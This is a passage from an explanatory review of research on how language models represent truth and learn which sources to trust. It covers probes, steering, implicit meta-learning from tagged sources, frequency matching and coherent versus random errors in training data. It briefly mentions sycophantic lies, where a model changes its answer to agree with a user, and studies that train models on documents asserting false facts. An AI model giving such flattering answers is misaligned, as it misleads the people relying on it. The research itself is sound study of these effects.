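The researchers see a less distinct version of the two phases here, because uncertainty keeps growing after memorisation has slowed. This holds for the later steps, but the three columns rise together for most of training. The researchers suggest the phases are less distinct because training keeps introducing new facts to a real model. Each fact may go through the two phases at a different time, but these averages can't show that. They also found no sign that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. The behaviour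 the toy model predicts therefore appears in a real model, but probably through a different mechanism.

Another result suggests that models' ability to track truth does not improve steadily during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether saved copies of OLMo-3 follow what is true or what merely sounds true. The prompt contained obvious claims labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance rose and fell suddenly during pretraining, although scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow strategies compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses.

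A model could have a truth direction throughout these swings and still sometimes pick the wrong rule from the examples, because the obvious claims in the prompt fit both rules. This is still a problem for the question of sources, because a signal that a model uses only intermittently would be a poor guide to what it should believe.

### What false sentences do to a pretrained model

If the hypothesis is correct, a model should be less confident in facts it has learned after reading false sentences. Researchers can test this on any finished model. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model, to complete sentences about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones.

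The hypothesis predicts this result, but so does a much simpler explanation. The earlier sentences were also about languages, so a model that had learned only the pattern "name, then some unrelated language" would do the same without tracking whether statements in general are true. The comparison also combines the harm done by false sentences with any help from true ones.

The researchers then tried to counteract the effect by steering. They averaged the model's layer 11 activations for true statements and for false ones, then added three times the difference between the averages to its activations at that layer. The correct language generally became more probable, even after false sentences. This is better evidence because it suggests that the direction influences the answer and isn't just a by-product of it.

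Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, looked more directly at how the truth of one sentence affects the next. They used school science questions in which a premise supports or contradicts a proposed answer. In Llama-2-13B, they shifted the premise's activations towards "false" along a truth direction. A probe on the same direction then gave lower probabilities to answers the premise supported, by around ten percentage points at most, and higher probabilities to answers it contradicted. Changing how the model represents the truth of one statement can therefore change how it represents the truth of another. But these statements were logically connected, and the co-occurrence hypothesis requires the effect to hold between unrelated ones.

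Their other results suggest that when a probe's output changes after a false sentence, the sentence's falsehood may not be the reason. One probe on Llama-2-7B, trained on answers without premises, gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. But replacing the premise with random characters moved the probe's output about as far as the real premise had, and an unrelated premise moved it almost as far. Training probes on answers with their premises reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

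### How general truth directions are

For this kind of tracking to work as a judgement about a source, a false claim about vaccines has to affect the model's confidence in the same page's claims about the moon. That requires a truth signal shared across subjects.

In a model's early layers, truth directions seem to track something simpler than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 labeled nearly all true statements false and nearly all false ones true. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would make exactly this mistake, and that is all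 the toy model detects.

By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well, so the model must be computing something closer to truth. But Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic and for statements that require counting appeared much later in the network than those for simple facts. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction.

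In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They tested five kinds of truth in a chat version of Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction does exist.

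It is less clear whether the model uses that general direction. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, most of the specialised directions increased its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, while the general direction reduced it. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would make it poorly suited to testing factual knowledge. The effects were small, but the co-occurrence hypothesis requires a general signal that the model uses, and only specialised directions helped here.

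### Whether false statements cluster in real text

The argument so far depends on the assumption that falsehoods appear together in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators marked whether each event happened. Of the events with a definite label, 2.09% are "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same document are both certain-false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The observed probability is 0.0009, about twice as high.

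In *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the label "certain-false" means that the text presents an event as not having happened, not that the text makes a false assertion. The researchers told annotators to judge each event only from the text and to ignore anything else they knew. One example describes a driver who braked but "was unable to stop in time". The stopping is certain-false, although the sentence may be accurate. If the collection had included a page asserting that NASA staged the moon landing, the annotators would have had to mark the staging as certain to have happened.

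The documents are also an odd choice for studying misinformation. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the underlying collection as 4,480 Wikipedia documents. The clusters in them are mostly reports of things that failed or never happened, presumably because some articles are about cancelled plans and failed attacks. One annotation rule may add to the clustering. If an event did not happen, annotators must also mark its listed preconditions as not having happened, which produces groups of certain-false events.

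Even at face value, the clustering is slight. Once one event in a document is certain-false, the chance that another is also certain-false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. By the same reasoning that gave H₂(ρ), learning the status of one event saves at most about 0.0003 bits in predicting the status of another. With perfect clustering at the same rate of falsehood, it would save about 0.15 bits, roughly 500 times as much. The total saving could be larger in a long document, which offers many statements to learn from, but tracking truth still helps prediction far more in the toy world than it would at these rates.

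The hypothesis is still plausible, because a page that denies the moon landing probably contains more false claims than an encyclopedia article, and on the open web the difference could be large. To measure it, someone would have to check individual claims against outside evidence and count how often false ones appear on the same page.

### Truth as whatever is most frequent

The toy world also makes truth easy to learn by definition, because the "correct" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. The model has no other way to find it. Suppose most pages in a training set said that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model would memorise that as fact. When it processed a page that correctly denied the claim, it would detect a mismatch and become less confident about everything that followed. It would be tracking agreement with the majority, which is useful only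 where the majority is right, and the majority may be wrong about the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

False statements in the toy world are also random, so the best prediction after one spreads probability evenly over all the attributes. Falsehoods on conspiracy pages are more predictable. After a claim that the moon landing was faked, a good predictor should raise the probability of a flat-Earth claim specifically, as in the example that introduces the hypothesis. The one-layer model only learns to give the facts it has memorised less probability after a false statement. To predict which falsehood comes next, it would have to learn which falsehoods tend to occur together, and that would bring the hypothesis much closer to an explanation based on personas.

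In the toy world, the model finishes memorising facts before the truth direction appears, so the direction can't have influenced which facts the model learned. In a long pretraining run, the model keeps seeing new facts after the direction has begun to form, and it could in principle learn less from a page that has already contradicted what it knows. These experiments didn't test whether that happens.

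## The view that models learn which sources are worth remembering

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, argue that reliability can affect learning itself, which Ravfogel and colleagues did not test. Once a model has learned that a certain kind of text is useful, it internalises new text of that kind more strongly. Internalising a statement means storing it so that the model later answers related questions as if the statement were true. For example, a model that had internalised the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would direct a visitor to Rome.

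This view predicts that a model will recall facts from reliable sources better even when the prompt contains no hint of the source, whereas the persona and co-occurrence hypotheses are mainly about how a model responds to the text in its prompt. Suppose a model trains on one new fact from Wikipedia and another from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and someone later asks it a plain question about each. If the view is right, the model is more likely to get the Wikipedia fact right. That would be surprising, because the training objective rewards a model just as much for predicting the 4chan post.

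### Random tags as sources

A pretrained model already has associations with real websites, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues invented two sources, each identified only by a random six-character tag. They used six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering facts such as occupation, nationality and date of birth, and replaced the people's names with random aliases. They then fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia in two stages.

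The first stage mixes definitions, which consist of a tag, an alias and a name, with questions and answers about the aliases. The reliable tag marks definitions that match the answers, such as one that defines xyz as Cleopatra when the answers describe xyz as a queen. The unreliable tag marks definitions that don't match, such as one that defines abc as Socrates when abc lived in the UK according to the answers. Definitions and questions are always separate documents, so a definition can only help with a question if the model has stored it.

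The second stage contains only definitions, all of new aliases. A definition with the reliable tag identifies bgn as Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag identifies qwe as Curie. There are no questions about either alias, so training doesn't reward the model for using one definition more than the other. The researchers then ask about both aliases without any tag. In the paper's illustration, the model answers "King" when asked about qwe, although it would have answered that qwe was a scientist if it had internalised the definition.

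Krasheninnikov and colleagues scored the model by exact match, the share of questions on which its answer was identical to an accepted one, and averaged the scores over 20 runs with fresh aliases and tags. The model scored higher on aliases introduced with the reliable tag. The researchers describe the difference as small but significant, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. They call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it usually takes an algorithm designed for the purpose, but here it came from ordinary training.

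After the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions tagged unreliable than on aliases with no definition. It had learned some of the false definitions, even though they didn't help it predict the answers.

In a variant, the researchers put each definition in the prompt, directly before the question. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, including for new aliases. This is the kind of inference from context that the other views describe. The model can't do this in the main experiment, because the question contains no tag.

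### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The effect depends on how consistently the tag predicts reliability. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model internalised definitions according to whether they fitted the answers. As the tags became more predictive, the difference in how strongly the model internalised definitions with each tag grew. At 95%, the tag outweighed fit with the answers, and the model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. If real sources work this way, a model would learn the occasional errors of a site that is nearly always right more strongly than the occasional truths of an unreliable site.

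The effect first becomes noticeable at about a billion parameters and is stronger in larger models. This doesn't necessarily mean larger models judge sources better, since the experiment relies on the model knowing certain facts (for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK), and small models know fewer of them.

By contrast, the effect shrank as batch size increased. Batch size is the number of documents a model processes before each update to its parameters. The effect practically vanished when one batch held almost the whole dataset. But the model also got worse at everything else, so the batch size may not be what removed the effect.

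The effect depended on word order and appeared reliably only when the person's name came last in the definition. This fits the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Web pages state facts in every order, so an effect this sensitive to phrasing would probably be inconsistent in real pretraining.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues replicated the result with GPT-Neo and Llama 2 models and with questions about films and books, but their results for T5, which has a different architecture, were unclear. They also found a weak version of the result in a small network trained from scratch. In that experiment, the aliases stood for numbers, and the questions asked whether an alias's number was in a list. When they trained the network on more questions about each alias, it could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, and the definitions no longer made a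 difference. A source's record may therefore matter mainly for facts about which the model has little other evidence.

### The tag the model had never seen

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which was absent from the first stage. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on aliases introduced with this new tag than on those introduced with the reliable tag. If the model had learned to trust the reliable tag, the opposite should have happened. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on the reliable tag's aliases.

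If the model had only learned to discount the unreliable tag, the reliable tag and the new one should have tied. The first stage may instead have linked both familiar tags to questions about occupations and dates, making them less helpful for a question about names. Whatever the cause, the two-stage experiment supports little more than a ranking of two familiar sources. It gives no reason to expect a model to learn more from Wikipedia than from a site it has never encountered.

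### Named sources

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a related experiment with named sources, in which the largest GPT-3 was fine-tuned on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, attributed different tasks to each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unsourced descriptions, each matching one of the two publications. The experiment tested which publication's description the model would give for the other 20.

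The model gave TechNews's description 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40, 100% when it had been right about 90% of them, and 92% when it had been right about three quarters. When the two publications were equally reliable, the model gave TechNews's description 60% of the time. The model therefore extended a publication's record to new cases, even when the record was imperfect.

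This is a less direct test of the view than the one with tags, because the model trained on both descriptions of every chatbot. It may have stored both equally well and then produced the one from the better source. The model also had only to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to act as the chatbot that the more reliable source described, early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as inference to an explanation. If one source's statements keep fitting the rest of the data, the source's reliability would explain the fit, and the model can infer that the source's other statements are reliable too. This interpretation describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

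Evidence from more natural text gives this view less support. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies models trained on whole documents that assert false facts, reports that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them had little effect on what the models learned. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their toy data as a limitation. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis that restates their claim, still relies on datasets of aliases.

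### Gradient alignment and selective retrieval

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One concerns gradients. The gradient of the loss on a document is the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. If the model takes a step of size η on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

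ΔL ≈ −η (g_d · g_q)

where g_d and g_q are the gradients for the definition and the question. The product is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and then learning the definition also helps with the question.

The hypothesis is that the first stage leaves these gradients better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training in small batches favours parameter values where gradients from different examples are aligned. In the first stage, this alignment is easier to achieve for true definitions than for false ones.

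The researchers measured the alignment after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, and found that the angle between the gradients was smaller for definitions with the reliable tag. This shows that the first stage had already prepared the model to learn differently from the two tags. But it explains little, because by the formula above, better alignment is almost the same thing as the result it is meant to explain. It is still unclear what produces the alignment, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim to have shown that small batches are responsible.

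The other explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways. During the first stage, it learns to retrieve definitions with the reliable tag because they help answer the questions. It stores new definitions with that tag in the same way, so it retrieves them too.

In the simplest version of this view, the model identifies which tag an alias came with when it answers a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to read the tag from the model's activations during a question. The probes failed with the standard word order, so the model probably isn't looking up the tag. The model might instead retrieve only from where it stores reliable definitions, and get noise when nothing is stored there. But the probes could not detect whether an alias had a definition at all, which is odd if some retrievals succeed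 and others return noise.

Probes can detect other facts about how a model learned an alias. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of aliases, one after another. Probes could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, and some of this signal remained after 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order. The model had kept a rough record of when it learned the aliases, though its training didn't require one. This result makes the failure to find the tag somewhat more informative, although the models were different.

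The researchers also suggest that the tags acquire meanings, so that the model treats the unreliable tag as "is not" and learns that qwe is not Curie. To test this, they trained a model on only the second stage, with the words "is" and "is not" as tags. It did better on the "is" definitions when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where a person lived, so the tags' meanings alone don't reproduce the full result.

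### Stored or retrievable

The model may remember definitions with the unreliable tag as well as it remembers those with the reliable one. During training, it predicted both kinds about equally well, and a difference appeared only when it had to use the definitions to answer questions.

A recent experiment with a similar design shows that a model can learn a fact and still fail to use it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two copies of a small Pythia model the capitals of fictional countries. In the first stage, one copy saw the facts only as plain statements, while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both then received identical training on new capitals, written as statements. Afterwards, both completed those statements correctly more than 99% of the time. Given a list entry such as "- Capital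 of X:", the copy first trained only on statements never produced the capital, while the other did 97.7% of the time.

The first stage helped even when its facts were false. When Jang and colleagues gave every country the wrong capital in that stage, the model later retrieved new capitals 68% of the time, averaged over two unfamiliar forms of request. The figure was 98.5% with correct capitals and 1% with statements alone. The wrong-answer training also used fewer forms, so the false answers may not be the only reason for its lower score. Most of the benefit still came from practice with the form of the request, not from learning which sources to trust.

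The result from Jang and colleagues suggests that a model might store a definition marked with the unreliable tag in a way that a plain question can't retrieve, though they did not test source tags. "Worth remembering" would then be slightly inaccurate, because a different prompt might recover much of what the model appeared not to have learned.

### Junk data and a marker

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store. They trained networks from scratch on invented biographies, each giving details such as a person's birth date, university and employer. The networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

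The researchers then made seven eighths of the training text "junk", biographies of 100 million other people. They measured the network's capacity for the useful facts only. The table compares this capacity with that of a network that saw each useful fact 100 times and no junk.

| Rest of the training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Loss of capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Junk | 100 | Up to 20-fold |
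| Junk | 300 | 3-fold |
| Junk | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| Junk | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Junk, with a marker on useful documents | 100 | 2-fold |
| Junk, with a marker on useful documents | 300 | None |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | None |

The marker is a special token at the start of each useful document, and nobody tells the network what it means. By these figures, junk could cut the useful knowledge in a network of 100 million parameters from about 100 million bits to 5 million, and the marker would restore it to about 50 million. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can detect by themselves which web domains are rich in knowledge.

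This effect is much larger than the one Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, and it comes from training from scratch. But every marked fact appeared at least 100 times, so the experiment doesn't show that the marker would make a model learn more from a single new statement. The marker may also work partly by keeping the two kinds of text apart, so that updates on junk disturb the useful facts less.

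Real web addresses may not work as well as a perfect marker. Gao and colleagues found that addresses speed up pretraining but could not explain why. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels helped but coarse ones made no noticeable difference.

### Useful is not the same as true

All the biographies in these experiments were invented, and the junk ones did not contradict the useful ones, so the junk was no more false than the rest. The only relevant difference was how often each person appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li say that each junk person appeared 0.2 times on average when there were 200,000 useful people. Their stated proportions seem to imply about 1.4 times, but either number is far below the 100 times each useful person appeared. Storing a fact that never comes up again does not improve later predictions.

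Their own example of low-value web text, the serial number of a random product, may be perfectly accurate. The last row of the table suggests the reverse problem, that a network may store false text. Heavily repeated text did no damage, because the network could learn it easily. A false claim that appears on thousands of pages would count as repeated text, so the network would probably store it.

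In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain what a model stores by its limited capacity. They mixed invented biographies with real web text and found thresholds below which models memorised almost none of the biographies. A model with 410 million parameters got almost none right when biographies made up 30% of the text, and 80% right when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a smaller model saw each one about 3,000 times and still scored near zero.

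Their account compares the benefit of storing different things. In simplified form, a model should give its next unit of capacity to the biographies when

r × b > (1 − r) × w

where r is the biographies' share of the training text, b is how much that unit would reduce the loss on biographies, and w is how much it would reduce the loss on web text. A larger model has already learned the most rewarding patterns in the web text, so w is smaller and the biographies are worth storing at a lower share. One consequence is that removing some of the biographies at random can increase the number a model memorises, because those that remain appear more often.

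The inequality has no term for truth, so a model can fail to memorize a reliable source's facts simply because they are rare. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model. Wikipedia's best-known facts also appear all over the web, but its obscure ones may not, and labeling the site as accurate would not by itself make those worth storing.

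The reliable tag in the two-stage experiment is closer to a marker of truth, since it marks definitions that agree with other documents. But the majority can be wrong, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world. If a misconception about a disease is common, a site that explains it in detail helps a model predict the many pages that repeat it, while a medical journal that contradicts it does not. Implicit meta-learning should then lead the model to internalise the site's new claims more readily than the journal's.

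Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could give bad sources consistent-seeming support. Conspiracy sites that borrow each other's claims help predict each other's text, so a model might treat a large enough group of them as useful even if every encyclopedia disagreed.

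## The view that frequency and consistency decide

If a large enough group of conspiracy sites can look useful to a model, models may not track reliability at all, only how frequent and consistent claims are. They would then give a false answer wherever it was more common than the true one.

The training objective favours this behaviour. Suppose a fraction q of the documents that address some question give the true answer, and the rest all give the same false one. If the model gives the true answer probability p, its average loss is

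−q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. A model that gave the truth more than its share would predict the documents less well. Giving each answer the probability with which it appears in the training data is frequency matching.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that pretrained models' probabilities should roughly match the data. If scaling a model's more confident probabilities up or down would reduce its loss, further training should make that change. The paper also lists "garbage in, garbage out" as a cause of errors, such as conspiracy theories, and leaves it to later stages of training to remove some of these errors.

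Real models do depend on frequency. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, how well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. Very small models also learn facts that fit a general pattern, such as that robins can fly, faster than exceptions. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) studied 32 models trained to fill in missing words. Its example is a model that predicts Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. The study found that how often words appear together influences models' answers, but it inferred this from already trained models and an assumed diagram of causes, because retraining on altered text was impractical.

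### When most sources are wrong

A model that only matches frequencies can be more accurate than any of its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each of 100 experts was right about a random fifth of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. After fine-tuning on the experts' paragraphs, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

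For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer, and the other 80 give wrong answers scattered over many alternatives, so the right answer is still the most common one. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of only about 20%, so it is more accurate than a single expert only with greedy decoding, which means always outputting the most probable answer. When the model instead chose answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The experts in this experiment were all equally reliable, so the model had nothing to gain from ranking them.

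Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had found the same effect in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained one model on games between players rated 1000 or lower, and another on players rated up to 1300, without giving either model the ratings. Both played at about 1500 when set to choose the most probable move nearly every time. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to less diverse data.

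Majority voting fails when the sources make the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, but argue that a model can still do well if people write more about what they know. Suppose one writer in ten knows a subject and is right 90% of the time, while the other nine are right 10% of the time. If all of them write equally often, 18% of their statements are true. If each writes in proportion to their accuracy, 50% are. True statements then easily win the vote if the false ones differ from one another, but only tie if the other nine writers all repeat the same misconception.

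In simulations of this kind, models with enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. But each expert seems to have made its own random errors, so the result doesn't show that expertise would overcome a single popular misconception.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

In all of these examples, the model favors the true answer because it is more common than any single false one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models still favor correct solutions when incorrect ones are equally frequent. In the main experiment, Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, such as simplifying an expression or solving an equation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect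 one. Both solutions had the same format, so a preference for formal-looking text could not affect the result.

Krestnikov compared two kinds of error. A random error changes a step unpredictably, for example by simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. A coherent error comes from applying the same false rule every time, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

The usual test for a preference is whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one incorrect solution. The largest model did so in 87.4% of pairs in which the error was random. The paper's first version, from March 2026, relied on such comparisons, but the revised version of November 2026 explains why they are misleading.

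Suppose an error can take four equally likely forms. A model that matches frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct solution wins every pair, although the model gives exactly as much probability to being wrong as to being right. A fairer measure counts all the errors at once:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(error))

The sum covers every incorrect solution the program generating the errors could have produced for that problem. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%, so frequency matching gets a neutral score. Counting only one of the four errors would give 80%.

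The table shows this share for the main experiment and for a variant in which each problem appeared with only one solution, which was correct half the time.

| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions shown | Random errors, one solution shown | Coherent errors, one solution shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
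| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

In the main experiment, only the largest model favoured correct solutions over random errors. In the variant, models with 12 million parameters or more did so. A model that hasn't learned the mathematics spreads its probability over the possible answers, most of which are wrong, so scores far below 50% don't mean that the small models preferred falsehood.

In the main experiment, the correct solution's share against coherent errors was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since a text with fewer tokens tends to be more probable. These models therefore showed no preference for the correct rule over an equally common false one.

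When the false rule was more common, the smallest model followed it. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. Comparing solutions in pairs is fair here because a coherent error has only one form.

### How much the 59% means

The preference against random errors is real but small on this measure. By the loss formula above, giving 59% probability to an answer that appears half the time raises the loss by only about 0.024 bits compared with perfect frequency matching. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to remove a bias of this size.

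Part of the excess could also come from the measure, because the share leaves out wrong answers that are not on the list of possible errors. If a model gave 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the listed errors and 15% to mistakes the program would never make, the share would be 0.50 / 0.85, which is also 59%. When Krestnikov checked the measure on models trained without any false solutions, the largest models scored close to 100%. Krestnikov acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictory solutions.

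One test gives some evidence that models favor correct solutions more than frequency alone would predict. Krestnikov showed the largest type of model four different random errors for every correct solution, so frequency matching would have given the correct solution a 20% share. Its actual share was 36.1%, or 31.4% when only solutions of equal length were counted.

The type of error also matters when models write their own solutions. With greedy decoding, the largest model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for the one trained on coherent errors. As with the simulated experts, some of this gap may arise because random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, leaving the correct one most probable.

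### The compression explanation

The experiments began from the idea that models prefer whatever is easiest to compress. A short set of correct rules can generate any number of right answers, whereas a model has to store random errors one by one. In an idealised learner, the total cost of describing the training data is

length of the rules + record of which rules produced each answer + answers, given the rules

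and the learner looks for the description with the lowest total. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so neither should have an advantage. On this account, the truth should do better as the false system becomes more complicated.

Krestnikov ran two experiments to test that prediction. In one, each problem was assigned a false rule at random from a set of several, instead of the same false rule every time. Going from two false rules to ten raised the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons from 79.1% to 90.1%, which seemed to confirm the prediction. But its share against all the possible errors fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. Adding rules gave the errors more forms, so each one was less probable.

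The other experiment used false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the preference for the correct solution over the single error used in training rose from 55.6% with one constant to 71.8% with 64. When the correct solution was compared with all the possible errors, the preference fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, and now describes compression as the motivation for the work rather than a measured mechanism.

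The rule with one constant is also an exception to the main result. Although the false rule was single and consistent, the correct solution's share was above 50% at every model size and reached 63.0% at 12 million parameters. Krestnikov points out that this type of error leaves the rest of the worked solution correct, but offers no measured explanation beyond that. So it would be too strong to say that models never favour the truth over a consistent falsehood.

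### Errors a model can learn to predict

A later test kept the list of possible errors fixed and changed only how errors were chosen for the training data. It used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and multiplication problems with about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers each. Half the training texts were correct. In one condition, the program that generated the data chose wrong answers at random. In another, it added one of ten fixed amounts to the correct answer, depending on the last digit of one of the numbers being multiplied, so a model could learn to predict the error from the problem.

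For models with 474 million parameters, the share of the correct answer was 54.9% with random errors and 43.4% with predictable ones, where 50% is neutral. The difference was similar at 3.08 billion parameters. Error patterns that depended on the last digits of two or three numbers were harder to learn and left the share just below 50%. A pattern that depended on all the numbers had the same effect as random errors because the models never learned it. The result therefore depends on whether a model can learn to predict the errors.

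On average, the models still favoured the correct answer over the specific wrong answer that the false pattern selected, giving it 65.1% of the probability the two shared. The results therefore don't show that the models came to prefer the false system. Together, these averages imply that roughly a third of the probability on the list went to wrong answers that neither the true rule nor the false pattern would produce. A model that had learned both would have given those answers almost no probability. The results look to me as much like confusion as belief in the false pattern, and Krestnikov says the data can't distinguish a shift towards the false system from lower confidence in the correct answer.

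### A test on Wikipedia

Krestnikov also replaced names, dates and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, each name always got the same replacement, so every mention of Paris might become Madrid. Models from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they didn't filter out consistent substitutions in natural text either.

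With random replacements, the models preferred the original about 70% of the time, but this figure is almost uninformative. A typical paragraph had eight details replaced, which allows so many false versions that a model matching frequencies would prefer the original in nearly every comparison. Listing all the false versions is possible only for paragraphs with a single replaced detail. Even those had about 2,800 alternatives on average, and a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia text gave the original only 5.6% of the probability. The experiment therefore supports the result about coherent errors, but not the preference against random ones.

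### Organised falsehoods

People who misremember a date get it wrong in different ways, so a model trained on all of their pages can still learn the right one. A conspiracy theory is closer to a coherent error, because many pages repeat the same claim and support it with the same story. On this evidence, whether a model learns the claim would depend on how often it appears compared with the correction, not on whether it is true. TruthfulQA collects falsehoods of this kind, which would explain why models scored so poorly on it. Krestnikov adds that coordinated errors could also get past methods for cleaning training data if those methods rely on errors being diverse.

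Some conspiracy theories are less coherent than this suggests. There are many incompatible accounts of who killed John F. Kennedy, and the pages that reject the official account are divided among them. Frequency matching would then favour the official account even if most pages rejected it. This doesn't apply to a single widely repeated claim, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, because the pages that make it all say the same thing.

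Chatbot behaviour can't settle how far this applies to pretraining. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) found that chat models tended to reject beliefs about UFOs but agreed moderately with more general ideas, such as the idea that nothing happens by coincidence. The paper speculates that developers' training targets specific beliefs more than the general outlook behind them. If so, a chatbot may reject a theory that its base model would have repeated.

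A more serious limit is that Krestnikov's training data has no source cues. Nothing in a problem indicates whether a correct or an incorrect solution will follow, so in the mixture formula the probability of each kind of source stays at one half. The experiments therefore test whether next-token prediction favours truth by itself, and can't show whether models use clues about who is writing.

Real conspiracy pages contain many such clues. *LOCO*, a collection for studying the language of conspiracy theories, has 23,937 conspiracy documents from just 58 websites, alongside 72,806 mainstream documents on matching topics. *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* uses a vocabulary extracted from this collection, with words such as "deception" that are typical of conspiracy writing in general rather than of any one event.

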